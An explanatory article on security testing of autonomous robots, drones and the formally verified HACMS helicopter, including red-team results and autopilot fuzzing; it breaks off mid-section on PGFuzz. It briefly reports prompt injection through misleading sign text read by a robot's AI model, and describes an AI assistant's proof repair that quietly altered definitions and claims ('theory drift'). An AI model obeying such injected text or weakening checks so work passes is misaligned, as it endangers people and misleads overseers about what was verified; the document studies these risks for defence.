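# How autonomous cyber-physical systems are tested against cyber-attack and their vulnerabilities monitored as they change

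## What it means for an autonomous machine to withstand a cyber-attack

A cyber-physical system, such as a car, drone, robot or insulin pump, is a machine whose software reads sensors and drives actuators. Many of these systems are now autonomous, meaning that they choose their own actions for a task without continuous human control. They often use machine learning but do not need it. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for people who test military systems during development, treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine and artificial intelligence as one way of doing the task.

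A cyber-attack on an office computer usually leads to the loss of data or money. An attack on a cyber-physical system can also injure someone, because the software controls motion, heat or doses of medicine. Testers look for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in design, code, configuration or a learned model that an attacker can use. They search across the attack surface, which is all the points through which an attacker can send data to a system or take data from it. Makers and operators must also check throughout the product's life whether old test results still hold, because the software and learned models change and attackers find new methods.

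### One delivery robot, from sensor to wheel

Pavement delivery robots are a convenient example because they are fairly simple and numerous. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* reports a fleet of more than 3,000 robots, with over 10 million deliveries in eight countries. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot* describes the 2017 model, which carries up to 9.1 kg and drives at walking pace through neighbourhoods the company has already mapped. It navigates with cameras, GPS and ultrasonic sensors.

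Such a robot repeats the same loop many times a second. *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of how these machines fail, uses xₖ for the robot's true state at step k, such as its position and speed. One pass through the loop runs as follows.

1. The sensors produce a measurement, yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ), where vₖ is noise.
2. An estimator combines that measurement with earlier measurements and commands into a best guess of the state, x̂ₖ.
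3. The controller picks a command, uₖ = π(x̂ₖ, rₖ), where rₖ is the goal, for instance the next corner on the route.
4. The motors carry out the command and the world moves on to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where wₖ stands for disturbances such as wind or a loose paving stone.

In step 3, the controller uses only the estimated state, not the true state, so it can work correctly and still brake for an obstacle that does not exist.

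Bulusu distinguishes a fault (a wrong signal) from an error (a wrong estimate) and a failure (a breach of some safety or mission requirement). A false satellite position is a fault, the resulting estimate that puts the robot two metres too far left is an error, and rolling off the kerb is a failure. An attacker can cause a fault without causing a failure. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces such chains of events for cars and gives conditions under which one step leads to the next. For example, hiding an object from a car's laser scanner leads to a collision if the car gives the scanner more weight than its other sensors, the deception lasts and the object is close. A test that stops once the detector is fooled does not show whether the car would crash.

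An attacker can enter this loop at six main points, which differ considerably in the access the attacker needs and in how many machines one successful attack affects.

| Entry point | What the attacker alters | Access needed | Reach of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor signals | Measurements | A position near the robot, or a sign on its route | Usually one robot at a time |
| Radio links | Commands to the robot, reports from it | Radio range | Robots in range |
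| Cloud account | Tasks, settings, stored maps | A login, from anywhere | Potentially the maker's whole fleet |
| Update channel | Any software on the robot | Control of the maker's release process, or a deceived owner | Every robot that installs the update |
| Supplier's component | Whatever the part does | A position at the supplier, or knowledge of a flaw in the part | Every product containing the part |
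| Training data | What a learned model recognises | A way to add or change examples | Every robot running the model |

An attacker can mislead a robot through its sensors without breaking into its systems. Spoofing means sending false signals that a sensor or receiver accepts as real. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) lists four effects of false satellite positions on robots: slow drift off the route, overshooting a waypoint, a wrong turn, and a false arrival at the destination. A newer attack works through cameras. Alvaro Cardenas, Cihang Xie and their colleagues at UC Santa Cruz found that misleading text on a sign can hijack a robot's decisions if its AI model reads the words as instructions.

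Radio links carry commands and reports between a robot and its operator. An attacker can jam these links, which cuts the robot off from its operator, or exploit a flaw in the software that receives the signals. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a Bluetooth flaw of this second kind.

Of the possible entry points, the cloud account has the clearest recent examples. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025) describes a security researcher's August 2025 examination of the servers that manage Pudu Robotics' restaurant and hospital robots. The servers checked that a caller had a valid login but not that the caller had any rights over the robot, so any account holder could send other people's robots on errands or change their settings. Fortune (2026) described a similar case with household robots,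 in which a user, Sammy Azdoufal, had access through a vendor's servers to nearly 7,000 robot vacuums in 24 countries, including their live cameras and microphones. In both cases the access was remote and did not require defeating a sensor.

Alshammari, Luo and Chen (2024), in *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Commercial Indoor Delivery Robot Systems*, collected manuals, datasheets and videos for 40 commercial models from 14 companies and found that 30% of the models relied on the vendor's cloud. The true share is probably higher, since a datasheet need not mention the cloud. They also mapped lifts, automatic doors, docking stations and touchscreens, each of which gives somebody in the building a way to interfere. They then examined the Android app that runs on one commercial robot and found no mechanism to detect altered code; they changed its user interface and the app still ran. They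 tested the app in an emulator, so how a moving robot would have behaved remains unknown.

Attackers can also reach the machine less directly, through updates, components and training data. The threat list in *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) includes fake update notices that trick owners into installing malicious software. Control of the genuine update channel is more valuable to an attacker, since an update can replace the robot's defences as well as its other software. A supplier's part may contain a flaw unknown to the robot's maker. Training data shape a model before the robot leaves the factory, and shared maps play a similar role afterwards. According to the quadruped survey, one poisoned map can cause repeated navigation failures in all the robots that download it.

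### The check that leaves with the operator

A driver whose navigation display suddenly shows the vehicle in the middle of a river ignores the display. The Department of Defense lists the loss of this "sanity check" among the reasons autonomous systems are easier to exploit, along with their heavy dependence on data from training, sensors, datalinks and updates. According to a University of Edinburgh project description, experienced people notice when a system is going wrong and compensate, and engineers have to build that intuition into an autonomous system's algorithms.

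In *Detecting Cyber-Physical Threats Against Autonomous Robotic Systems in Routine Missions*, Bezemskij (2017) tested whether a small robotic vehicle could detect attacks on itself. The vehicle first recorded how its sensor data normally behaved, noise included, and then flagged departures from that profile. Bezemskij attacked it with replayed messages, a rogue device on its internal network and a magnet near its compass. Detection was promising for most of the attacks, but it depended on the missions being routine. A normal profile is much less reliable for a robot that drives on new streets every day.

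Putting a person back in charge gives only limited protection. Engineers distinguish a human in the loop, who must approve each decision, from a human on the loop, who watches and steps in when necessary, and a human out of the loop, who does neither. Starship's robots mostly operate with a human on the loop. Starship Technologies' *7 million deliveries and counting* reports over 99% autonomy, with remote assistants on standby. But the Department of Defense cites missile defence as a case where operators may have too little time to judge, or may simply trust the machine. A remote assistant also sees the street through the robot's own cameras and radio link, so an attacker who controls those can mislead the assistant too.

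### Resistance, resilience and safety

People use "secure" for at least three properties, and a machine can have one without the others. Resistance means keeping the attacker out. Cyber resilience means being able to keep working during a successful attack and recover from it. Safety means avoiding harm, whatever the cause.

Test results are easier to interpret when resistance and resilience are kept separate, because they are measured differently, though official definitions sometimes combine them. One definition used by the Department of Defense, for example, describes operational resilience as the ability to "resist, absorb, and recover from or adapt to" a harmful event. To measure resistance, testers record whether attackers got in and what resources they needed. To measure resilience, they let the attack succeed, then record how much of its job the machine still does and how long it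 takes to return to normal. Bulusu would add that operators must be able to find out afterwards why the machine failed.

An autonomous machine can be unsafe even when nobody attacks it. In March 2026, two delivery robots crashed into a Chicago bus shelter. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026) discusses difficulties such robots face, including that clean glass is harder to see than dirty glass. Conversely, a machine can be safe but have very little resilience. A robot that halts whenever its position sensors disagree may be quite safe on a pavement, though not halfway across a road, but anyone who wants to stop deliveries can easily do so by making the sensors disagree.

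### Means of testing and ways of recording the evidence

A penetration test is an authorised attempt, limited in time and scope, to break into a system. A red team is a group authorised to attack as a real adversary would, so that its employer can judge the defences as a whole. Fuzzing uses a program to feed the system large numbers of generated inputs and watch for failures. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that software or a design has a stated property. It can cover every input, but only for that property and under the assumptions of the proof.

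Once the machine is in use, a runtime monitor checks its inputs or behaviour and can trigger a safe response, such as slowing down. After a change, engineers run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to see whether what worked before still works.

The records matter as much as the tests, because someone other than the tester usually has to rely on them. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has a property such as security, with evidence attached to each claim. In a dynamic assurance case, software uses data to re-evaluate some of the claims while the system runs. A software bill of materials lists the software components in a product, so its maker can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is a public, numbered entry for one known vulnerability. For example, CVE-2025-2894 covers a hidden access route in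 the Unitree Go1, a commercial robot dog, and is the subject of Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

### Why clean trials say little about an attacker

Suppose testers send a robot on n independent trips, under conditions picked at random from those it will meet in service, and see no failure. If the true failure rate per trip is p, the chance of n clean trips is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

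(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Three hundred clean trips therefore give a bound of about 1%, which is respectable for ordinary reliability. If the rate were 1%, 300 trips would all be clean only 4.9% of the time.

The 1% bound from the 300 trips does not hold against an attacker, because it limits the average failure rate under random conditions and an attacker does not choose conditions at random. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and other factors. If there are a billion equally likely combinations and exactly one sends the robot into the road, the failure rate on random trips is one in a billion. The 1% bound is then true, and the 300 trips have about three chances in ten million of including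 the bad combination. But an attacker who knows that combination and can reproduce it can make the robot fail every time.

Running more random trials helps little. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes three billion trips without a failure, or about 95 years at one per second, and could still miss a single bad combination among a trillion. An attacker can search more efficiently. Alshammari and colleagues assume one who buys or rents the same model and studies it at leisure. The worst input may also be one that sampling from ordinary service would never produce, such as a forged satellite signal. The assumption of independence also fails, because identical robots share the same flaws. One missing permission check at Pudu exposed many customers' robots at once.

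Testers who care about attackers therefore have to search for bad inputs too. If they find none, they can conclude only that their own search failed to find any. When a red team failed to take control of an unmanned helicopter with formally verified software, the result showed only that this team could not do so with the access and time it had. No formula like 3/n can convert that result into a failure rate for all attackers.

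### How the evidence ages

Even a very good test only describes the system as it was that day. Four kinds of change can later invalidate its results, and they require different responses.

After a software update, engineers can compare the old and new code line by line and rerun the affected tests, but they can misjudge small changes. Bulusu gives the example of a changed sampling frequency, which looks harmless but can make a stable controller unstable. Updates may also come faster than engineers can thoroughly test them; the Department of Defense's guidebook accounts for weekly or even daily updates.

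Retraining a model can leave its code untouched while changing a large set of learned numbers that nobody can usefully read line by line. The guidebook imagines a vision component that appears to recognise stop signs but has learned to react to a certain shade of red. Retraining might fix or introduce this fault, and finding out would require new tests. The search for hostile inputs also has to start again, because the input that causes the worst failure may differ between the old and new models.

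Online learning changes the model while the system is in use, so there is no release date on which to repeat the tests, and any result is what the guidebook calls a "snapshot". In the guidebook's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces. Rarely used skills can also vanish as new experience overwrites the original training. Two robots that were identical when they left the factory may differ after a month. Attackers can also use the training data to influence a robot for as long as it keeps learning, since whoever controls what it experiences has some control over what it learns.

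Finally, someone may invent a new attack on a system that has not changed. Engineers have used motion sensors to detect false satellite positions, because a spoofed position should disagree with the movement the sensors measure, but the quadruped survey cites more recent results in which attackers neutralised such detectors. Regression tests cannot reveal new attacks because they repeat old ones. The maker has to hear about a new attack, which depends partly on having somewhere to receive reports. BobDaHacker at first accused Pudu of ignoring weeks of warnings. After meeting the company, BobDaHacker published a correction explaining that the early emails had never reached the right people and that work on a fix had begun once they saw the report. Pudu has since set up a dedicated address for security reports.

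## An unmanned helicopter rebuilt with proved software

The best-known attempt to protect vehicles through formal verification is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In three 18-month phases ending in 2017, researchers rebuilt the software of a hobby quadcopter, which they renamed the SMACCMcopter, and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 2.1-tonne helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A professional red team attacked the aircraft before the rebuild and after each phase.

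### The baseline attacks

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, consider an attacker who has no physical access to the vehicle but knows everything about it, including its source code. They concentrated on remote attacks because one person can launch them against many vehicles at once. To limit the work, they assumed that the hardware was correct.

The red team had six weeks for its first assessment. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, shut out the legitimate operator and flew the aircraft itself. Fisher and her co-authors suspect that the manufacturer had cared more about making sure somebody could always control the quadcopter than about keeping strangers out.

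Boeing's engineers were confident that the helicopter was immune to attack, according to DARPA's *HACMS* case study. The red team compromised it within an hour. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, attribute this to configuration and memory faults involving third-party components. The attackers could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the developers of its new operating system kernel.

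### From architecture model to flying code

Both rebuilt aircraft have two computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and keeps the aircraft stable, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs extras such as the camera. The helicopter's original mission software was a single application of 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux, so an attacker who got into one part could reach the rest.

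The engineers first modeled the new system in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a precise notation for listing components, the connections between them and the processors they run on. The model leaves out the code inside each component. If the model has no connection between two components, no data should flow between them.

They then gave components contracts. A contract pairs an assumption about what a component receives with a guarantee about what it does in return, and a tool called AGREE (Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment) checks that the contracts fit together. A small example, adapted from Hardin (2025), in *Automated SysML v2 System Model to Memory-Safe Language Code Generation*, has two components in a row. The first turns x into y and guarantees y < 18 as long as x < 10. The second turns y into z and guarantees z < 38 as long as y < 20. To show that the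 pair together keeps z below 38 whenever x is below 10, AGREE has to establish two things:

- x < 10 and the first guarantee imply the second assumption. They do, because y < 18 implies y < 20.
- x < 10 and both guarantees imply the overall guarantee, z < 38. They do, because the second guarantee is z < 38.

AGREE does not analyse the inside of either component, so the method scales to a whole aircraft. If somebody weakens the first guarantee to y < 25, the tool produces a counterexample such as y = 22, a value for which the second component guarantees nothing. Real contracts also cover behaviour over time. The engineers used AGREE to check the protocol that lets several ground stations share control of the helicopter. One station may be allowed to move the camera, for example, but not to set a new route. However, AGREE assumes that the lowest-level components meet their contracts, and engineers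 have to establish this by other means, which can include ordinary testing.

Galois, a software company, designed a language called Ivory for writing the components. Many attacks on C programs make the program write outside its allotted memory. Ivory removes the features that allow this: arrays have a fixed length, pointers are never null, and programmers cannot do arithmetic on pointers or convert unsafely between types. The team used Ivory to rewrite all the quadcopter's flight control functions, as well as critical control and communication functions on the helicopter. An attacker cannot take over an Ivory component by sending it an overlong message, but the component may still calculate the wrong turn, because memory safety does not guarantee correct calculations.

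The components on the mission computer run on top of seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and communication. A program can use an object only if it holds a capability, a token that names the object and the rights over it. The designers proved that seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of C behave as their specification requires. They also proved that no component can gain more authority or modify more data than the access policy allows. Writing the kernel took about two person-years, and proving it correct took eleven more. On the aircraft, seL4 kept security-critical software in one partition and Linux, with the camera software, in another.

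Finally, a tool called Trusted Build generated the system image from the AADL model, including the connecting code and the operating system's settings. This mattered because a programmer configuring thousands of capabilities by hand could easily open a channel that is not in the model. Most of Trusted Build is unverified, although the team verified the communication code it uses on seL4.

In phase 1, Boeing's engineers put seL4 underneath the helicopter's existing Linux system. In phase 2 they rewrote part of the mission software and added authentication, and in phase 3 they moved on to the flight computer's outer control loops. They also added a geofence, a runtime monitor that overrides other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area.

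### Following one command through the argument

Cofer and colleagues use the claim that the aircraft "executes only unmodified commands from the ground station" to show how the pieces combine. They split the claim into two parts, that the encryption algorithm is correct and that every command passes through decryption before the aircraft executes it.

The second part depends on the routes in the architecture model, which a program can trace. The simplified rule is that a component receives only properly decrypted commands if every component that sends it commands either is the decryption component or itself receives only properly decrypted commands. On the quadcopter, the trace runs backwards as follows.

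1. The flight computer accepts commands from the internal network.
2. On the mission computer, only one driver can write to that network.
3. The driver takes commands only from the cryptography component.
4. The cryptography component receives raw radio messages and forwards only those that pass authentication.

The camera software can send image data to the cryptography component for transmission to the ground, but it has no link to the driver. If a designer added such a link, the trace would reach a component that had never decrypted anything, and the claim would fail.

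The argument so far applies only to the architecture diagram. It extends to the aircraft because Trusted Build derives seL4's configuration from that diagram, and seL4 blocks routes that the configuration does not permit. Ivory makes it much harder for a malicious radio message to take over the cryptography component. The argument still assumes that the encryption is strong and the key is secret. Even if the claim is true, an attacker could record a genuine command and send it again, unmodified, an hour later, so the authentication scheme also has to reject old messages.

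### Attackers with the source code and a foothold

The red team knew more than most real attackers would. It had the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and binaries. According to *DARPA's HACMS Program*, a short summary by Fisher, the programme's founder, the team's members even took part in design meetings.

| Round | What the attackers had | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, both aircraft | Six weeks, documents and source code | Control of both aircraft |
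| End of phase 1, quadcopter | Six weeks, full knowledge, wireless access only | No break-in |
| End of phase 2, both aircraft | Six weeks, full knowledge, administrator rights in the Linux partition | No remote break-in and no escape from the partition |
| End of phase 3, helicopter in flight | A planted USB device and malicious camera software | Some subsystems compromised, safe flight unaffected |

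The phase 2 test is the most informative. Administrator rights let the red team run any program alongside the camera software, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. During one quadcopter flight, the team destroyed the vision application, but the flight-critical functions kept working. In the terms used earlier, the phase tested resilience as well as resistance.

The in-flight attacks took place in February 2017. The USB device simulated one that a dishonest or careless maintenance worker might plug in. The virus on it tried to spread from the data logger and disable the camera. The malicious camera software, which simulated an attack through a compromised supplier, tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. Neither attack succeeded, and the safety pilot did not touch the controls.

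The safety pilot could switch off the autonomous system and fly by hand, so this flight was less dangerous than it sounds when DARPA stresses that it was willing to risk two pilots' lives. The attacks were also prepared in advance and had known entry points. The flight was good evidence that isolation works in real time on a full-sized aircraft, but the six-week tests are better evidence of how well it holds up against an attacker who is free to search for weaknesses.

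In its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the red team found the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack". It recorded no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components it assessed in the last phase. These are strong results, though nearly all the published accounts come from people who built or funded the software. The red team also worked as a "friendly adversary", reporting problems so that the builders could fix them in the next version. As a result, the final aircraft had been hardened against this particular team's methods.

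It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had an unencrypted radio link, and ordinary authentication would have prevented that hijacking without them. Nobody rebuilt the same aircraft to the same design with conventional code, so the programme had no control group. The phase 2 test comes closest to isolating the proofs' effect, since the attackers started inside and had to defeat the kernel or its few permitted channels. An unproved kernel might also have lasted the six weeks, but the proof gives a reason to expect the isolation to hold beyond the test, provided the proof's assumptions are true.

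### What the proofs assume and omit

The first assumption is that authorised users are trustworthy. Cofer and colleagues treat every command from such a user as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft, because they did not want to limit what a military operator may do. An attacker who steals an operator's identity can therefore do whatever the operator can, and the researchers see no straightforward way to prevent this.

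Proof also cannot rule out jamming, since nobody can keep an attacker off the radio spectrum. The developers could prove that the quadcopter eventually acts on a valid command it receives, but not that the command will arrive. They could still specify how the aircraft behaves when the link fails.

Much of the helicopter's software remained unverified. Its flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system, because of the hardware Boeing used. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The camera partition ran ordinary Linux, which the kernel's developers expected to contain vulnerabilities, and the networking component was written in standard C. A flaw in the networking code would let an attacker inject or alter packets, but encryption should stop those packets from being accepted as commands.

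Even the proofs for seL4 had gaps. Its security proofs excluded timing channels, in which one program learns a secret from how long another program's operations take. The proof of correct start-up covered a precise model of the initialising program rather than its code. The developers also concede that they connected their theorems to the security analysis of the whole aircraft only informally.

The properties above do not prevent sensor deception. A forged satellite position arrives through a permitted channel, so the aircraft can fly to the wrong place without violating any of them. A compromised camera, though unable to write to the flight computer, can also send false data to the mission software, which has to detect that the data are wrong.

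Fisher and colleagues give an example of where errors survive in verified software. John Regehr and his team tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. In six processor-years of testing, the team found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's verified middle section, though they found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

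### Has nobody ever hacked it?

DARPA writes that "to this day, the system has yet to be successfully hacked." Besides the red team's work, it cites a public trial in August 2021 at DEF CON, the hacker convention in Las Vegas. Air Force Magazine reports that DARPA invited anyone to attack the quadcopter, which was prevented from flying for safety. Attackers had access to the camera software and could crash it or the whole virtual machine around it, but nobody got from there to the flight controls. Ground controllers could restart the virtual machine remotely and recover the camera.

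DARPA's sentence is true only if "hacked" means taking over flight-critical functions, because attackers had repeatedly wrecked the camera side. The system also hasn't faced much sustained attack. DARPA and Air Force Magazine do not mention how many people took part at DEF CON or how long they spent, and attackers could not mislead the quadcopter's sensors in flight because it was grounded. These were also research prototypes, which criminals and foreign militaries had little reason to attack. However, the quadcopter's source code is public, and a researcher who broke it would gain recognition.

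Attackers have also improved since 2017. In the programme of the seL4 Summit (2026), Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation says that AI code analysis was a nuisance in early 2025 but was finding critical vulnerabilities in early 2026. Attackers can now examine far more code in six weeks, particularly in the unverified parts.

A fair reading is that no one is known to have crossed from the camera partition into flight control. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) makes a much stronger claim, suggesting that a proof of correct behaviour "implies someone cannot hack it". The programme's own managers, Fisher and colleagues, were more careful, stressing that proofs apply only when their assumptions hold and that the guarantees may be weaker than users need.

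### When the architecture changes

An engineer who adds a connection, moves a program to another processor or rewrites a component may invalidate part of the helicopter's assurance. With a conventional assurance case, somebody has to notice this and revise the document by hand.

The HACMS team built a tool called Resolute to do part of this work. Engineers write general rules for when a claim holds, and Resolute applies them to the current AADL model to generate the assurance case. Under one rule in Hardin's presentation, a process's memory counts as protected from alteration by other processes if the process runs on seL4 or if every process sharing that memory is memory-safe.

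Suppose an engineer moves a navigation process from seL4 to another operating system. The first condition no longer holds, so Resolute checks every process that shares the memory. If one of them is an old logging program with no evidence of memory safety, the claim fails, and the engineer finds out before the aircraft flies. Similarly, a new link from the camera to the network driver would make the command claim fail the next time Resolute ran.

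These assurance cases always match the architecture, as Cofer and colleagues write, but a patch inside a component can leave the architecture model unchanged. Resolute would then generate the same assurance case even if the patch had introduced a flaw, unless another tool rechecked the underlying evidence. Resolute's assurance cases are also based only on the design, unlike dynamic assurance cases.

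### When the code changes

Code changes take a lot of work because the proofs are so much longer than the programs. The seL4 proof had about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of C. A proof assistant such as Isabelle, which checks the seL4 proofs, can replay the old proof after a change and show where it breaks, but someone then has to repair it.

DARPA's current programme on the problem is Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS). The programme's page describes 42 months of work on tools that ordinary software engineers can use, including tools that reduce the labour of proof repair. An earlier DARPA project, *Proof Engineering, Adaptation, Repair, and Learning for Software*, aimed for moderate changes to code to require only moderate, automated repairs to proofs.

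The aerospace company Collins leads one PROVERS team, INSPECTA, which includes several developers of the HACMS tools. Its engineers write contracts in the system model, and the code generator HAMR is meant to translate them into contracts for components written in Rust, a memory-safe language. The verifier Verus then tries to prove that each component's code meets its contract. AGREE checks that the contracts fit together, and seL4 keeps the components isolated from one another.

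This arrangement limits how much must be proved again after a change. If a programmer rewrites a component but keeps its contract, only that component's proof needs redoing. If the contract changes, AGREE has to check the neighbouring components again. In the earlier example, weakening the first guarantee from y < 18 to y < 19 would not require a redesign, but weakening it to y < 25 would. *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*, a project page from UNSW Sydney's Trustworthy Systems group, which works on seL4, lists re-verifying changed components with little effort as a goal of the phase that ended in September 2026.

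Changes to the kernel or the processor are harder to contain. The seL4 Summit programme describes how proof engineers recently extended the security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors. They had to develop new techniques because, on these processors, data from virtual processors and floating-point units can remain in physical registers when the kernel switches between programs. An operator who moves an seL4 system to a new chip needs to check which proofs exist for it.

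INSPECTA's work on a real product is at an early stage. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports that Collins's RapidEdge software, which coordinates several drones, ran unmodified in a Linux virtual machine on seL4. It completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included the real computing hardware, although two of its applications had to run elsewhere because they did not fit on one processor core. Cofer counts the kernel's isolation and the single exposed interface as security benefits. However, the article on the helicopter, which began with an equivalent step, states that putting an existing system in a virtual machine adds no security by itself, and that the gain comes from splitting the system up afterwards. Collins plans to add firewalls and a behaviour monitor in later versions.

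### Letting AI repair the proofs

Language models are well suited to proof repair because a proof assistant rejects any step that does not follow, so wrong guesses do no harm. Language models combined with search have proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. Proving these theorems is easier than maintaining a proof, though, because the theorems and their definitions are already written.

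*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a case closer to real maintenance. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that reclaims memory other programs no longer need. Its developers extended it to handle data that programs can modify, which invalidated a property the old proof relied on. They used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to help repair the proofs. People still had to review the theorem statements and definitions, but these are much shorter than the proofs.

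Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) report INSPECTA's latest results in *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*. They tested Codex on the Isolette, a standard example based on the temperature control of an infant incubator. Without help, Codex worked for more than 33 minutes and could not finish a single block of contracts. With reusable rules for turning English requirements into contracts, it produced more than 40. In another experiment, the system repaired about 17 type errors in its application code and passed every verification check in under 20 minutes.

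The improvement is large, but the recorded run with the rules used a newer version of the model than the run without them, so the rules may not explain all of it. The application code was written in a subset of Scala, and work with Rust on seL4 was planned but not yet done. The system was also repairing code it had just written, which is a different task from repairing an old proof after someone else's change.

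An AI model that is allowed to edit more than the proof may weaken what is being proved, since that is often the quickest way to make a failing proof pass. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes something similar in a project about the control of two water tanks, where ChatGPT had helped explore proof strategies. Isabelle accepted all 16 files with no unproved steps, but a later comparison with the original outline found changes to definitions, assumptions and even some of the public claims, which the paper calls "theory drift". On an aircraft, the equivalent would be a valid proof that only authenticated commands reach the motors, after someone had quietly loosened the definition of "authenticated".

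*CAPRI* (2026) presents a proof repair tool for Isabelle designed for this problem. The developer declares which parts of a project the repair process may change, and the tool checks that it changed nothing else. A person still has to judge whether the protected definitions describe the real machine well enough.

PROVERS has its own red team, and a separate federally funded research centre is to measure the results. Collins Aerospace (2024) planned to test INSPECTA's tools by supplying changes in requirements, which would directly test whether assurance can be maintained when a system is revised. As of December 2026, no findings from the red team appear to be public, and the last phase runs until September 2027. The HACMS attackers were given software whose proofs had been written for that version. No comparable test seems to have been published yet for an aircraft whose proofs were repaired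 after a change.

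## Drone autopilots searched automatically for dangerous inputs

Few drones run software with proofs like the helicopter's, so testers usually have to search for dangerous inputs. Much of the published work uses ArduPilot and PX4 because anyone can run these two open-source autopilots in a simulator. Many commercial drones rely on them. Operators send an autopilot commands, such as an order to return home, and set its configuration parameters, which are numbers such as the steepest permitted tilt. Wind and sensor readings also affect what it does. In *PGFUZZ*, Hyungsub Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021) counted 1,140 parameters, 58 commands and 168 environmental factors in one version of ArduPilot, far too many to try in every combination.

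### When the program runs but the aircraft fails

A fuzzer needs an oracle, which is a criterion for deciding that a test has failed. Ordinary fuzzers look for program crashes and illegal uses of memory. That suits a web browser, but an autopilot can run without either while the aircraft goes out of control.

ArduPilot once had a bug in how it handled requests for a new speed. It checked the drone's current speed against the permitted minimum, when it should have checked the requested speed. An attacker could slow a delivery drone to a crawl, and the drone would then reject every command to speed up. An ordinary fuzzer would have missed the bug because the program never crashed. ArduPilot's developers have since fixed it.

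### RVFuzzer and the search for instability

*RVFuzzer* (Taegyu Kim, Chung Hwan Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses the movement of a simulated quadcopter to judge whether an input is dangerous. The tool needs only the compiled autopilot, not its source code.

1. RVFuzzer sends a new value for the parameter, just as a ground station would, and the drone flies a mission with several sharp turns.
2. The tool compares the state the controller is aiming for, r, with the state the sensors report, x. Over a leg of the mission lasting w seconds, the average gap is (1/w) ∫ |r(s) − x(s)| ds. A drone that should hold a roll of 10° but stays at 12° throughout the leg has a gap of 2°.
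3. If the gap exceeds a threshold derived from ordinary flights, the test has failed. It also fails if the controller's aim drifts away from the mission, since a drone can fly quite steadily in the wrong direction.
4. RVFuzzer picks the next value by halving the range that remains.

The tool first searches between the default value and the maximum by testing the value midway. If that value makes the drone unstable, the boundary of the safe range lies below it. Otherwise, the boundary lies above it. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests are enough to find the boundary among 1,000 values (2¹⁰ is 1,024). The tool then repeats the search between the default and the minimum.

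This shortcut relies on the assumption that once instability begins, it persists or gets worse as the value moves further from the default. Control theory gives this assumption some support, but Hyungsub Kim and colleagues found a parameter that was harmless at zero and at its default, yet could crash the drone at a tiny value in between. RVFuzzer would have classified the whole range as safe.

Some values are dangerous only in combination with others, so RVFuzzer repeats its search with the other parameters at their lowest, default and highest safe values. For PX4's limit on how fast the drone may pitch, this raised the share of the documented range found to be unsafe from 0.4% to 88%. Wind can also make values unsafe. ArduPilot's limit on tilt had no unsafe values in calm air, but 13% of its range was unsafe in a strong wind because the drone could not lean far enough to hold its course.

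RVFuzzer found 89 bugs, 42 in ArduPilot and 47 in PX4. In 63 of them, the autopilot accepted dangerous values outside the documented range. The other 26 are more troubling because the documented range included dangerous values, so an operator who followed the manual could lose the aircraft. Developers had already patched two of the 89. By publication, they had confirmed eight of the remaining 87 and patched seven.

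### PGFuzz and the rules in the manual

A drone can fly smoothly and still do the wrong thing, for example by ignoring the loss of its satellite signal. PGFuzz therefore tests whether an autopilot obeys its own documentation. Its developers wrote 56 rules: 30 for ArduPilot, 21 for PX4 and five for a third autopilot, Paparazzi. They used metric temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and by when, in which □ means "always" and ◇[0,k] means "at some point within k seconds". The rule that a drone in brake mode must come to a stop becomes:

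□(mode = brake → ◇[0,k] position stops changing)

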